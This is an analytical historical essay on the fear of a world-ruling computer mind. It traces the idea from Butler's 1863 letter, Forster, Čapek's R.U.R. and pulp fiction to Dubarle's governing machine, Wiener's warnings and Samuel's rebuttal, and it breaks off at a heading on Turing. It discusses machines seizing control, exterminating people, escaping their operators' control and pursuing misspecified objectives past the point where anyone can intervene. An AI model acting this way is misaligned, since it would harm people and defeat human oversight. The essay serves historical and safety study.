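# The fear of a world-ruling computer mind: its history in fiction and early computing, and how it compares with later accounts of AI takeover

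## What the fear claims, and its forms before the electronic computer

The fear of a world-ruling computer mind is the fear that thinking machines will one day govern humanity or wipe it out. It is a familiar subject of novels, plays and films, and philosophers and computer scientists have debated versions of it in academic work since about 2000. The fear centres on a global computer-mind, which is a single artificial intelligence, or many computers acting as one, with worldwide reach and aims of its own. The feared outcome is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world against humanity's will.

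Parts of the fear cannot have come from computing, because they are much older than the first electronic computers, which date from the 1940s. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote to a local newspaper that machines would come to hold supremacy over the earth. Over the next seventy years English novelists, a Czech playwright and the writers of American pulp magazines (cheap fiction monthlies) took up the idea, using steam engines, pneumatic tubes or artificial flesh where later writers would use computers.

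### The argument in five steps

Most of the people who spread the fear told it as a story, and a story can leave its reasoning unstated. Written out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. People join computers into one system, or build a single machine that does the work of many.
2. The system has aims of its own.
3. Those aims conflict with ours.
4. The system has the means to enforce its aims.
5. It therefore rules us or eliminates us.

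A machine has an aim of its own, in the modest sense needed here, if it steers towards a result that people did not choose, or keeps steering towards one after they have changed their minds. A thermostat does neither, because it steers a room towards a temperature that someone has set and does not resist being reset or switched off. A machine can have such an aim without having feelings, and it can be in conflict with people without hating them, just as two farmers who get on well are in conflict if they want the same water. The means could be weapons, but control over food, power and communications would also serve, as would a supply of people willing to carry out orders.

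Joining the machines matters because it turns many parties into one. A thousand separate computers with different aims might do great damage, but they would get in one another's way, and none of them would govern. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no effective rival a "singleton". Extermination doesn't require a single mind, since many separate machines could kill people without one directing them.

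The conclusion also assumes, though the list doesn't include it, that people fail to stop the process in time. A reader could accept the first four steps and still expect an engineer to notice trouble early and cut the power. Anyone who tells the story has to explain why nobody does, and the explanations differ more than the plots do.

### Rule, extermination and the word "criminal"

Ruling people and exterminating them require different machines. A machine dictator has to watch its subjects, give orders and punish disobedience for as long as it rules, and its subjects may overthrow it while they are alive. Extermination is irreversible and needs no administration afterwards, but the machine must be able to find its own fuel, repair its own faults and build its own replacements. A machine that still relies on people for any of this has a reason to keep some of them alive, whatever else it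 thinks of them. Rule could also lead to extermination if a machine killed people once it no longer needed them. But a good argument that a computer could run a country does little to show whether it would kill the inhabitants.

A harsher version of the fear also makes the ruler a criminal, meaning that neither law nor conscience restrains it. The claim about law is easy to accept, because a machine that had taken over the world would also control the courts, and would be a lawbreaker only under the law of the people it had overthrown. The claim about conscience is harder to accept. Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act, at least for serious offences, so an object without a mind, such as a falling rock, can kill someone without committing murder.

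A guilty mind need not be a hateful one. A burglar who shoots a witness because she is in the way may bear her no ill will, but a court will still convict him. By that standard, the word would apply to a machine that worked out that its plan would kill people and then went ahead, but not to one that killed because of a fault or because its owners had neglected it, however many people died.

George Eliot had already imagined a case that is hard to judge by this test. In a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), which *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the subject on Tim Taylor's website, covers in some detail, her narrator foresees machines that repair and reproduce themselves. They put the unskilled out of work, then the clever, and finally have the planet to themselves, where they carry on the equivalent of speeches and debates with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the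 silence." Such machines might plan and foresee as well as any murderer while having no inner life. People disagree about whether that amounts to a guilty mind, but the fear does not depend on the answer, because it would make no difference to the people under such machines. "Lawless" is the safer word because it describes the absence of any check on the ruler without making a claim about the ruler's mind.

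### Butler's masters and parasites

Writers discussed machines that make other machines before Butler did. Benjamin Disraeli marvelled at them in his novel *Coningsby* (1844). *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) opens with his remark and surveys early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve. Butler connected the topic to Charles Darwin's ideas about evolution in his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. The Press, of Christchurch, published it under the pen name Cellarius on 13 June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared.

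Butler argued that machinery had advanced much faster than any animal or plant, from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship Great Eastern. People kept and improved the machines that served them, so usefulness to humans did for machines what natural selection does for living things. People were now adding a "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. He reasoned that if this continued for enough ages, people would become the inferior race.

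In Butler's letter, machines come to rule humans without conquering them. Humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be happier for their "domestication under the beneficent rule of the machines." Butler expected the machines to be kind because they need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, produce their young. A farmer looks after his cattle for similar reasons. Butler recognized that his case for gentle treatment rested entirely on this dependence. He conceded that machinery already helped make machinery, and that machines might one day grow reproductive organs of their own, but he thought that day remote.

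Butler then called for "war to the death". He wrote that people should destroy every machine without exception, and that if they said this was impossible, it proved they were already slaves. This is hard to reconcile with beneficent rule, though he may not have meant the two to be consistent. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, commentators still disagree over whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it, and it is unsafe to read a letter in which he muses on the courtship of steam engines as a plain forecast. His closing argument is also weak if taken literally. People's inability to give up machinery overnight shows that they rely on it, but they rely on wheat in the same way without being ruled by it.

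Butler therefore describes the outcome that the fear predicts, machine supremacy, but gives an odd account of how it comes about. No one has to enforce the machines' rule, because each new machine suits the people who build it. He flatly denies that the machines have aims of their own. They have the contentment of "a spirit that knows no wants" and are free of jealousy, avarice and guilt.

Butler's views changed. In "Lucubratio Ebria", a second letter to The Press in July 1865, he treated machines as additional limbs of the human body, and credited the plough, the ship and the printing press with making people what they were. In the preface to the revised edition of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he recalled that the 1863 letter was the first part of the book he wrote. But the three chapters called "The Book of the Machines" drop the letter's idea that machines would be kind masters. In these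 chapters, machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests", and people work to make them breed better because they profit from it. As machines even out the differences between strong and weak people, natural selection stops keeping human bodies fit, and the body may eventually shrink to a useless remnant.

*Erewhon* also answers the objection that no machine has ever given birth to another. It points out that a flower cannot breed without a bee, and that most ants in a colony never breed at all. Butler compared a complicated machine to "a city or society", in which other machines make the parts and the population as a whole reproduces even though no single member can. The people of his imaginary nation heed the warning and ban machinery.

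A parasite differs from a master in having interests opposed to those of its host, and so *Erewhon* contains the conflict that the 1863 letter lacked. It still contains no intention. A tapeworm has no designs on anyone, and Butler's machines flourish at human expense only because people go on choosing them. (This was the book that Alan Turing had in mind in 1951 when he said that machines might take control.)

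Butler did not explain how a machine might come to have aims. Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, got further in a paper he read to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. He described a device whose "brain" was a set of wheels, with bands that tightened whenever two wheels turned at the same time, so that the device would learn to associate one thing with another. It could learn from good and bad results and acquire instincts for keeping itself in a desired state. If such machines made others like themselves, with small accidental variations, the ones best at supplying themselves with fuel would last the longest. A drive to keep going would then arise without anyone having built it in. The paper was not published until 1994, so the idea had almost no readers before then.

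Fiction writers could simply imagine a machine with wishes. In "The Discontented Machine" (1894), by the American journalist Adeline Knapp, excerpted in HiLobrow's *Radium Age AI* (2022), a cutting machine in a shoe factory becomes conscious and presents its employers with demands. One employer replies that the market is full of machines willing to do the work if it refuses. Knapp's machine has aims, but it has no power because it is on its own.

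### Forster's Machine, which wants nothing

In *The Machine Stops*, written for the Oxford and Cambridge Review, E. M. Forster (1909) went to the other extreme and put everyone inside a single machine. People live underground, each alone in an identical six-sided room. The Machine covers the planet and supplies them with air, light, food, medicine and music, and they see and speak to each other through it. Beds are the same size everywhere, because a different size would mean rebuilding the Machine, and when the beds fail, they fail in Sumatra, Wessex and Brazil on the same day. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, describes the setting as a world state whose isolated inhabitants are connected only by an electronic mass communications network.

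That state is a deadly dictatorship. Officials examine every infant at birth and kill those who seem likely to grow strong. Kuno, the rebel of the story, asks to become a father and is refused. When he climbs to the surface without a permit, he is threatened with Homelessness, which means death by exposure to the outer air. But the threat comes from a Central Committee of human beings, which also publishes the Book of the Machine, a manual that people have begun to kiss and pray to.

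In Forster's story there is plenty of power, but no one holds it, and he was careful not to make the Committee the villain. It announces each new development, he wrote, but is no more the cause of it than kings were the cause of war. Every year everyone serves the Machine with more efficiency and less intelligence, and nobody understands it as a whole, since the people who did died long ago.

Little in the story besides Kuno's own words suggests that the Machine itself holds power. He comes close to saying that it does when he tells his mother, "The Machine develops — but not on our lines," and he believes that it would let people die if it could work without them. But he is frightened and making a speech. As far as the reader learns, the Machine commits only one act of violence without human orders, and its repair system, the Mending Apparatus, carries it out. Long white tubes come up out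 of the shaft to clear away whatever is out of place. They drag Kuno back underground, and by his account one of them pierces the throat of a woman who had come to help him. The apparatus could do this without a motive, because it treats people as debris.

In the end the Machine kills nearly everyone by breaking down. First the music goes wrong, then the fruit and the bathwater, and people complain for a while and get used to it. When the beds stop coming, the crowd decides that someone must be trying to make himself king. The Committee of the Mending Apparatus admits that the Apparatus itself needs repair. One day the whole communication system fails, then the light and air, and the people in the tunnels die because they can no longer live anywhere else. Kuno says as he dies that a few of the Homeless have survived on the surface.

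Forster acknowledged a debt to Butler, as Taylor and Dorin point out, and the flabby, toothless bodies in the rooms come straight from *Erewhon*. His own contribution was to show how little of the five-step argument a catastrophe needs. His Machine is worldwide and can kill people because they depend on it for every breath. It can do so without having aims or being hostile to anyone, so the common reply that computers don't want anything doesn't answer Forster. However, competent maintenance would prevent his disaster, and people who worry about a mind in control of the world usually have a different kind of disaster in mind.

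### Čapek's workers, who mean it

The killing becomes deliberate in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* He wrote it in 1920, and it opened in Prague early in 1921, reached New York in 1922 and came out in English in 1923, according to *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a page on the play at Seton Hill University. The play gave English the word "robot". Its robots are artificial people made of living material, closer to what a later reader would call clones or androids than to electrical machines. A corporation mass-produces them in an island factory as tireless labour (Čapek, 1920). Domin, who runs the factory, says that "to manufacture artificial workers is the same thing as to manufacture gasoline motors". In his view, a worker no more needs to feel happy or play the piano than a motor needs ornaments.

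The trouble starts when one of the factory's scientists tries to improve the robots by giving some of them more human feelings, including pain and irritability. The robots come to despise the people they work for, kill nearly everyone and surround the factory. The last humans, trapped inside, believe they can bargain with the secret formula for the living material, because without it the robots will die out when the existing ones wear out. But Helena, Domin's wife, has burned the manuscript. The robots win, then discover that they cannot make more of themselves. In the last scene, two robots fall in love, which gives the new race its only hope of a future.

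Most of the five-step argument is here. The robots have aims and know what they are doing, their quarrel with humanity is the old one between workers and owners, and they outnumber humans. They have the strongest claim of any machines in the early literature to be called criminal in the full sense. Their unity is much looser than a shared mind, though. They act together as an army or a class does, because they are all of the same make and can understand one another. Domin sees this as the weak point and proposes, too late, to build "national" robots in future, with a different language for each country, so that they will hate each other and never unite again.

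Butler had argued that machines would keep humans alive for as long as they needed their help to reproduce. Čapek's victorious robots do need that help, but they exterminate humans instead of ruling them, out of resentment and apparently without having thought it through. A machine's dependence on people therefore protects them only if it acts sensibly in its own interest rather than out of anger.

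Čapek doubted how much anyone should make of his invention. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of the play in London, he replied that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots." *R.U.R.*, sometimes cited as a prophecy about technology, is at least as much about factories and the people who own them.

### Wright, Campbell and machines that design machines

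American magazines began to cover the subject regularly. The English author S. Fowler Wright published "Automata" in *Weird Tales* in September 1929 (Wright, 1929). He extended the quickening pace of invention into a far future where machines no longer need people to service them and have begun to design their own offspring. Butler had rested his hopes on machines' dependence on people, which Wright's story removes. Wright presented the takeover as the next stage of evolution, and thought his contemporaries could no more foresee it than the first ape to pull branches together for shelter could have foreseen a cathedral.

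John W. Campbell, later the most influential editor in American science fiction, was 22 when he published "The Last Evolution" in Amazing Stories in 1932. The narrator, according to Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity*, is the last thinking machine on Earth. People and machines have lived together peacefully, but with no productive work left, most people have become idle and the human population has dwindled. Then invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a better machine to meet the attack, which leads to a still better one, and within a night they have advanced beyond their makers' understanding. They beat the invaders, but too late to save humanity. The last two men accept this calmly. In the closing pages of *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), the machines are "the children of men", humanity's heirs rather than its killers.

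The machines in both stories improve much faster than Butler's, which needed ages because human buyers and builders had to do the selecting. A machine that designs its successor can bypass those humans, a shortcut that later writers on superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, would also emphasize. Campbell used it to save the planet in his fiction, and rapid self-improvement does not in itself make a machine hostile.

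His story "The Machine", published in 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart, comes closest of these stories to depicting a governing mind. On a distant planet, a human-like race builds a thinking machine and sets it the task of making better versions of itself. The resulting Machine meets all their basic needs. They spend their days on games and love affairs, lose their intelligence and manners, and start to worship it. Unlike Forster's Machine, Campbell's sees that its presence is harming its people, and it leaves the planet so that they will have to learn to live without it. It is a single mind that a whole population depends on, and nobody directs it from day to day. It leaves because it cares what becomes of them, but nobody could stop it from ruling as a dictator, so everyone's safety depends on its character.

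### The survey of 2018, and what was missing in 1935

Taylor and Dorin traced the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve from the 1860s to the 1950s, in scientists' speculation as well as in fiction. Besides the works above, they covered J. D. Bernal, Laurence Manning and Philip K. Dick. Bernal, a crystallographer, imagined self-reproducing space colonies and people with largely mechanical bodies in 1929. In Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), robots from another world find it comical that humans, who feed and tend machines all day, consider themselves the masters. In Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), killer robots develop new and more human-looking models on their own.

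The fear Taylor and Dorin found most often was that machines would replace humanity as the dominant intelligent species. Several writers imagined friendlier arrangements, but Taylor and Dorin judged that none was fully convinced by them. Works from *Erewhon* to "The Machine" describe bodily and mental decline through too much comfort, while Bernal, and Butler in 1865, hoped machinery would strengthen humanity. Most of the writers thought the rise of intelligent machines was inevitable. Only Čapek seriously considered how to control the machines' reproduction; Butler and Bernal thought people could control it only by giving up technology altogether.

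The survey may not reflect what people in general expected. Taylor and Dorin acknowledge a possible bias towards dystopia in the works, most of which were written by young white men. They searched mainly in English, and Čapek is the only author they discuss at any length who wrote in another language. Stories also need something to go wrong, so they were always likely to favour conflict over contented coexistence. Finally, the survey covers machines that reproduce, so it leaves out thinking machines that rule the world without reproducing. It does not include Lionel Britton's play *Brain*, staged in London in 1930, in which people build a giant artificial brain that comes to direct the world's affairs. The survey therefore can't show that such a mind was unthinkable before the war.

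Butler, Forster, Čapek, Wright and Campbell each present only part of the argument. Forster describes a single worldwide system, but it has no aims. Čapek's robots have aims and a grievance, and are numerous enough to act on it, but they have no common mind. Campbell's Machine has a mind and a people who depend on it, but it leaves them. None of these works describes separate machines combining into one that then turns against humanity. Nor does any describe a machine that keeps power by collecting facts about a whole population, predicting what its members will do, and issuing orders based on those predictions.

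## The governing machine: Dubarle, Wiener and Samuel

On 28 December 1948, the Paris daily Le Monde published an article on cybernetics by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar whom Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique* describes as trained in mathematical logic. Dubarle had been reading *Cybernetics*, which Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had published that October. Wiener took his title from the Greek for a steersman and used it to name the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Dubarle spent most of his article explaining this new science. In the last third, he asked whether it might lead to a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, which would steer a whole society by gathering facts and predicting behaviour.

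Dubarle had few real examples to draw on. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, points out that almost no computer worthy of the name existed when Dubarle wrote, and certainly none in France. A prototype at Manchester, probably the first in the world, had run that June. Triclot traces Dubarle's examples to Wiener's book and a few pieces in the French science magazine *Atomes*.

### Politics as a game

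Dubarle began with machines that engineers had already built or expected to build soon. An anti-aircraft predictor works out where a plane will be when the shell arrives, using the plane's type, its recent course and the fact that the pilot knows he is under fire. A chess machine could defeat any plan that depended on seeing four or five moves ahead. Other machines might search the world's libraries or run a postal bank. All of them, he wrote, collect data, work methodically on a set problem until they solve it, and carry out the solution if necessary. (The full text is in *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French collective hostile to computer technology.)

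Dubarle asked why such a machine could not be applied to economic life or public opinion, which show some statistical regularity. It would collect figures on production and markets, combine them with what is known of average human psychology and the measures open to a government at that moment, and calculate how things would probably develop. He could imagine a state using such machines for every political decision. He thought the task would be much simpler, at least on the face of it, if one government ruled the planet.

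Dubarle acknowledged that human behaviour can't be calculated exactly. The machine would have to work with probabilities, which would make its task harder but not impossible, since the anti-aircraft predictor already used them to estimate where a dodging pilot would fly.

Dubarle used game theory, the mathematics of choosing well when the outcome also depends on what others choose, to get from forecasting to power. John von Neumann had developed it for games with fixed rules. Dubarle treated politics as a game with many players and incomplete rules, in which the machine would make the state the shrewdest player in every area and the only one coordinating across all of them. He gave no example, but suppose grain merchants plan to hold back their stocks until the price rises. A government that predicts this can release its own reserves first and force them to sell at a loss. If it can do the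 same in every market, each player faces the choice Dubarle described, between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. The state would need no violence because it could win within the game.

Dubarle thought the machine was still some way off, "perhaps fortunately". The volume of data was one obstacle, but a worse one was that people change the rules as they play, partly in reaction to the results, so a forecast may be out of date before anyone can use it. The Gallup poll had just predicted that Harry Truman would lose the American presidential election, and he had won. As far as Dubarle could judge, a society would be stable enough to calculate under only two conditions. Either most of the players don't know what is going on, and the informed few exploit their ignorance and may even arrange to maintain it, or most of them willingly leave the game to one leader or a handful.

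Dubarle then turned to Thomas Hobbes, who had argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. Hobbes called the resulting state an artificial man. Dubarle thought Hobbes's Leviathan a pleasant joke compared with the one that now threatened. He pictured an enormous world city, worse than hell for any clear-sighted person, where deliberate injustice would be the only possible condition for the "statistical happiness of the masses".

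His two conditions suggest why he thought the new Leviathan was so much worse. Hobbes's subjects know that they have a ruler and what they get in return for obeying. But if the forecasts stay accurate only because people are unaware of them, telling people the truth would damage the system, so the ruler always has a reason not to tell them.

### How much the argument proves

Dubarle's machine has the reach and the means to rule the world, but no aims of its own. The aims belong to the state, or to whoever runs it. People would carry out this kind of takeover, using a computer as their main tool, and Dubarle never claimed that the machine would take over by itself.

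The argument also depends on only one player having a machine. Dubarle allowed for a world divided among several states, but if two of them had equally good machines, neither could reliably outguess the other. Neither state would then have to choose between ruin and cooperation with the other, though their citizens would still face that choice.

Wiener had warned in *Cybernetics* against expecting too much of the mathematics. TECFA, an educational technology unit at the University of Geneva, quotes his complaint that the runs of social statistics are "excessively short". He saw little use in combining steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process, which had transformed steelmaking. A method that learns from past data needs a long record made under roughly constant conditions, and industrial societies rarely have one.

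Dubarle also soon became less alarmed. Triclot recounts that in the September 1950 issue of the magazine Esprit, which was about cybernetics, Dubarle wrote that the resources for scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. The magazine's editor, Albert Béguin, now raised the alarm instead, in an editorial called "The Age of Robots". Triclot also offers an explanation for why a French reader would have seen a calculating machine as an administrator. Louis Couffignal, who led the main French computing project, was modelling his machine on an office full of human calculators. The project closed in 1952 without producing a computer in the modern sense.

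### Wiener in 1950: a helpless machine and its owners

Wiener took the article seriously enough to quote a long passage from it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), his book on cybernetics for general readers. He thought the governing machine was helpless by itself and far too crude to have purposes of its own, so he did not expect it to seize control. He feared instead that one group might use such machines to tighten its hold on everyone else, or that political leaders might manage their populations without the machines, but by methods as narrow and indifferent to human potential as if a machine had designed them.

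He also thought that people's variety protected them for the time being, because the machine could not cope with the range of things they might do. It would dominate only a society whose members had become nearly interchangeable. But a ruler who wanted better forecasts could try to make people more alike, much as everyone in Forster's story lives in an identical six-sided room.

Wiener was still saying much the same two years later. Arthur Samuel (1981), formerly a researcher at IBM, commented on a paper Wiener wrote in about 1952 and quoted its conclusion that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings." Samuel thought this exactly right. He also noticed that it rested on Wiener's belief that computers would always be severely limited because they could not match the brain's compactness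 and complexity.

Wiener's warning about the machines' owners therefore doesn't depend on a theory of machine minds or on how good the machines are, though better machines make it more urgent. His reassurance about the machines themselves held only while they stayed crude. Recent work on people seizing power with AI starts from much the same concern as his warning.

### Wiener in 1960: machines that learn

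By the end of the decade IBM had a program that played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice. The program features prominently in Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article that grew out of a lecture he had given the previous December. Wiener began by attacking the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. People often took this to mean that a machine must always remain under its maker's control, and had laughed at Samuel Butler for that reason. Wiener rejected the belief entirely, writing that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and that this could make them both effective and dangerous.

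Wiener explained how learning changes a game-playing program. A simple program gives fixed weights to factors such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move, adds them up for each legal move and picks the move with the highest total. An opponent who finds a trick that beats it can therefore use the trick again. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and then plays with those, so old tricks may stop working. According to Wiener, the checkers machine could clearly beat the man who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of this, and had therefore escaped from his "completely effective control".

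"Control" is a strong word for what the programmer had lost. He could no longer predict the machine's moves or beat it at checkers, but he could still switch it off, and nothing outside the checkerboard was affected. Wiener's case for danger rests on the machine's speed as well as its originality. He accepted that people might in principle understand anything a machine did, but argued that they might not understand it until long after the machine had finished, just as a driver may notice a wall only after hitting it.

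In the article, Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be perfectly sound but who falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are. Similarly, an off switch does no good unless the operator learns in time that he should use it, and he loses much of his understanding of what a program is doing and why when it revises its own weights.

Wiener also made a weaker argument, which compared intelligent machines to slaves. He wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman owner, and that Butler's catastrophe would come nearer in the same way as machines improved. But the Greek had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and his intelligence only helped him fulfil them. Wiener gave no reason to think that a better checkers program would develop any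 goal besides winning at checkers.

### The wish granted to the letter

The most influential part of the article concerns what is now called a misspecified objective, a goal that, carried out as stated, produces a result that the people who set it did not want. This can happen even if the machine never rebels. Wiener's main illustration is a ghost story that he had also retold in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, at least in the 1954 revised edition.

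In "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, a sergeant major brings back from India a dried paw that will grant three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner used his last wish to die, and the sergeant major found his own experience too terrible to describe. His friend Mr White takes the paw and wishes for £200 to finish paying for his house. The next day a man arrives from the factory where White's son works. The machinery has killed the son, and the company, while accepting no responsibility, is giving the family £200. White wishes for his son to be alive again. In the night something knocks at the door, and White uses his last wish to make it go away.

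White's first wish named a sum of money but left out everything he would have thought too obvious to mention, above all that nobody should die for it. He could have added that condition, but the paw could then have blinded him or burned down his insured house, and he had no complete list of the things he cared about. His second wish, meant to repair the first, had the same fault, because he asked for his son back without saying in what condition. He also couldn't see where the money was coming from in time to stop it. Wiener thought a wrongly stated purpose was so dangerous in a machine for this last reason, because the machine's action could be too fast and irrevocable for anyone to interfere with.

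The story is an unfair model of a machine because Jacobs's paw does more than grant wishes literally. A holy man has put a spell on it to teach people that they interfere with fate at their peril. Without that spell, the paw might have provided the money harmlessly, for example through a small legacy from a distant aunt.

Wiener's own example, a bottle factory, involves no malice. Its owner programs it for maximum productivity, and the unsaleable stock bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The objective depended on the number of bottles, regardless of how many customers there were, so another bottle was always an improvement. This kind of harm becomes more likely the harder a machine pursues its objective, because the machine is free to use up anything the objective leaves out.

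Wiener's highest-stakes example was nuclear war. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would decide when to push the button. They would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points but sacrificed everything else, including the nation's survival. Wiener wrote that before starting such a machine, people had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

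*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) treats this passage as an early description of the value alignment problem, which is how to match a machine's goals to human values that people can hardly state in full. The reading is fair because Wiener distinguished the danger of a wrong objective from the danger of a hostile machine, though he did not use the word alignment and offered no method for it. In his war game the owners lose too, unlike the state in Dubarle's article, which knows what it wants and gets it.

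### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, disliked the conclusions Wiener drew from it. He published a reply in Science on 16 September 1960 and called it a refutation. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. He was deliberately defending the claim that Wiener had attributed to the man in the street. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a version in which he contradicts Wiener by name.

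Samuel argued that a computer's conclusions follow from its program and its data. If it seems to have an intention, he reasoned, either the programmer specified that intention in advance, or the machine derived it from the programmer's intentions by rules that the programmer also specified. He concluded that anyone who thinks a machine can form a will of its own must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

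This reply is stronger than it may look now. Samuel knew the program better than anyone, and he was asking Wiener to explain how a machine would acquire a purpose that nobody had put there. Wiener had not done so, and the slave comparison doesn't explain it. Samuel also had a moral point. If a machine does harm, someone built it, chose its objective and put it to work, and talk of machines taking over excuses that person. Two decades later, in 1981, Samuel still thought that Wiener's followers did science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings", and he called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession". He judged those worries largely unjustified by events, which was reasonable at the time.

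Samuel allowed one possible exception. Some researchers were proposing neural networks, the type of system used in today's language models. These machines, built from artificial neurons, would acquire their behaviour through training, so nobody would know exactly what the connections inside them did. He thought the networks of the day, closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, were no threat. If practical ones arrived, he wrote, people would need to look at the implications much more closely than he or Wiener had.

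Other computer scientists shared his general view. Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT, compares the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but nobody would think of banning. His comparison appears in the same magazine pages as an interview with Wiener titled *Machines Smarter Than Men?*. Wiener had said something similar in 1950, but the comparison doesn't answer what he said in 1960, because a knife doesn't search for methods its owner never considered.

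### Does a bad objective need a will?

The phrase "nothing comes out which has not been put in" can mean either that the program and data determine the output, or that the programmer knew or intended the output. Samuel's argument establishes the first meaning, which is true of the machines he had in mind and also of long division. But to show that a machine cannot do something terrible that its owners did not expect, he would need the second, which is false even of long division, because people do long division to find answers they don't already know.

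Samuel's own account of subsidiary intentions describes how Wiener's accidents happen. The owner of the bottle factory specifies maximum production, and the machine, correctly following its rules, derives the lesser aim of buying more glass. The error lies in what the owner specified, not in any will of the machine's. Samuel could fairly have blamed the owner for the bankruptcy, and Wiener might have agreed, but the owner would still be bankrupt. Samuel's argument that machines have no will also doesn't answer the point about speed, since an operator can still learn too late what the machine is doing.

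Samuel's checkers program supports Wiener on the question of originality, and it is good evidence because Samuel reported it himself. He wrote in his paper's abstract that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, which was less than Wiener's figure. Samuel gave the program the rules, a "sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features of a position that might matter. He did not specify how much each feature mattered, or even whether having more of it was good or bad. The program worked these out itself, using a method Samuel had supplied.

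Samuel's program also needed a sense of direction. In an early part of the work, it remembered positions along with scores for how good they were. Samuel saw a problem when a player had two kings against one. Nearly every move led to another position that counted as won, so the scores gave the program no basis for choosing the move that would finish the game, and it could wander in a winning position indefinitely. He had asked for positions with winning scores when he wanted wins, and he corrected this by making the program prefer the shorter route to a win. Samuel, who denied that machines were dangerous, had described a very small case of a misspecified objective in a machine with no will.

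But the same case shows why Samuel felt safe. He understood the game, could see the fault coming, and could change the scoring whenever he liked. The program did nothing to stop him, and it never developed a goal other than the one he had given it. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a milestone that "never lived up to the billing". Beating Samuel was a modest test of its play, since he was an amateur.

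Samuel's claim that we must believe either in magic or in a mechanical human will is weaker than the rest of his reply. Many philosophers think that human actions have ordinary physical causes and that people still have real intentions. On that view, showing that a machine's behaviour has causes does not show that the machine lacks intentions. Wiener did not need to settle this, because his bottle factory example holds whichever view is correct.

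A machine can therefore pursue a bad objective without a will, and on that point Wiener's argument was stronger than Samuel's. But Wiener had shown only that machines could cause disastrous accidents, not that one could rule. The factory in his example overruns because its owner finds out too late, and the owner could have stopped it if he had known sooner. A machine that ruled would have to keep acting after people had noticed and tried to intervene. Neither man explained why a machine would do that, and later accounts of AI takeover had to find a reason. Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

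### *God and Golem, Inc.*

Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion published in 1964, the year of his death. In its opening pages he connects power with control and treats the judgement of human purposes as a matter for ethics and religion. He again discusses machines that learn to play games, and he retells the story of the monkey's paw. He warns more bluntly than before that a machine told to win a war game will try to win by the rules it has been given, even if its own side is exterminated, unless the definition of victory includes that side's survival.

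Wiener did not withdraw his older warning about people. He was particularly hard on those he called gadget worshippers, who admire machines for being faster and more accurate than human beings. He suspected that some of them also wanted to avoid blame for dangerous decisions by leaving them to a device that nobody fully understands and everybody assumes to be objective. This motive connects the two dangers he had described since 1950. Samuel was right that responsibility stays with the people who set the machine going, but they can use the machine to hide that responsibility, and people who want to do so are unlikely to check its objective carefully.

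Wiener thought machines could help people, but would make "supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019). He did not expect a future in which people could lie in a hammock while robot slaves served them. He wanted people and machines to share the work, with each doing what it does best. In machine translation, for instance, a competent human reader should check the result. That is sensible for translation, since the reader can take as long as she needs before anyone acts on the text. It is much harder to do in the push-button war he wrote about, where machines are used in large part because they can act faster than people.

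## Turing, Good and the public on machines taking control

The accidents Wiener described need only a fast machine and a badly stated goal, so a machine no cleverer than its owner could cause them. By contrast, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, suggested in two radio talks in 1951 that machines might come to think better than people. People might then lose their dominant position. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, later argued that the gap between machine and human intelligence could open very quickly.

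### Turing's two talks

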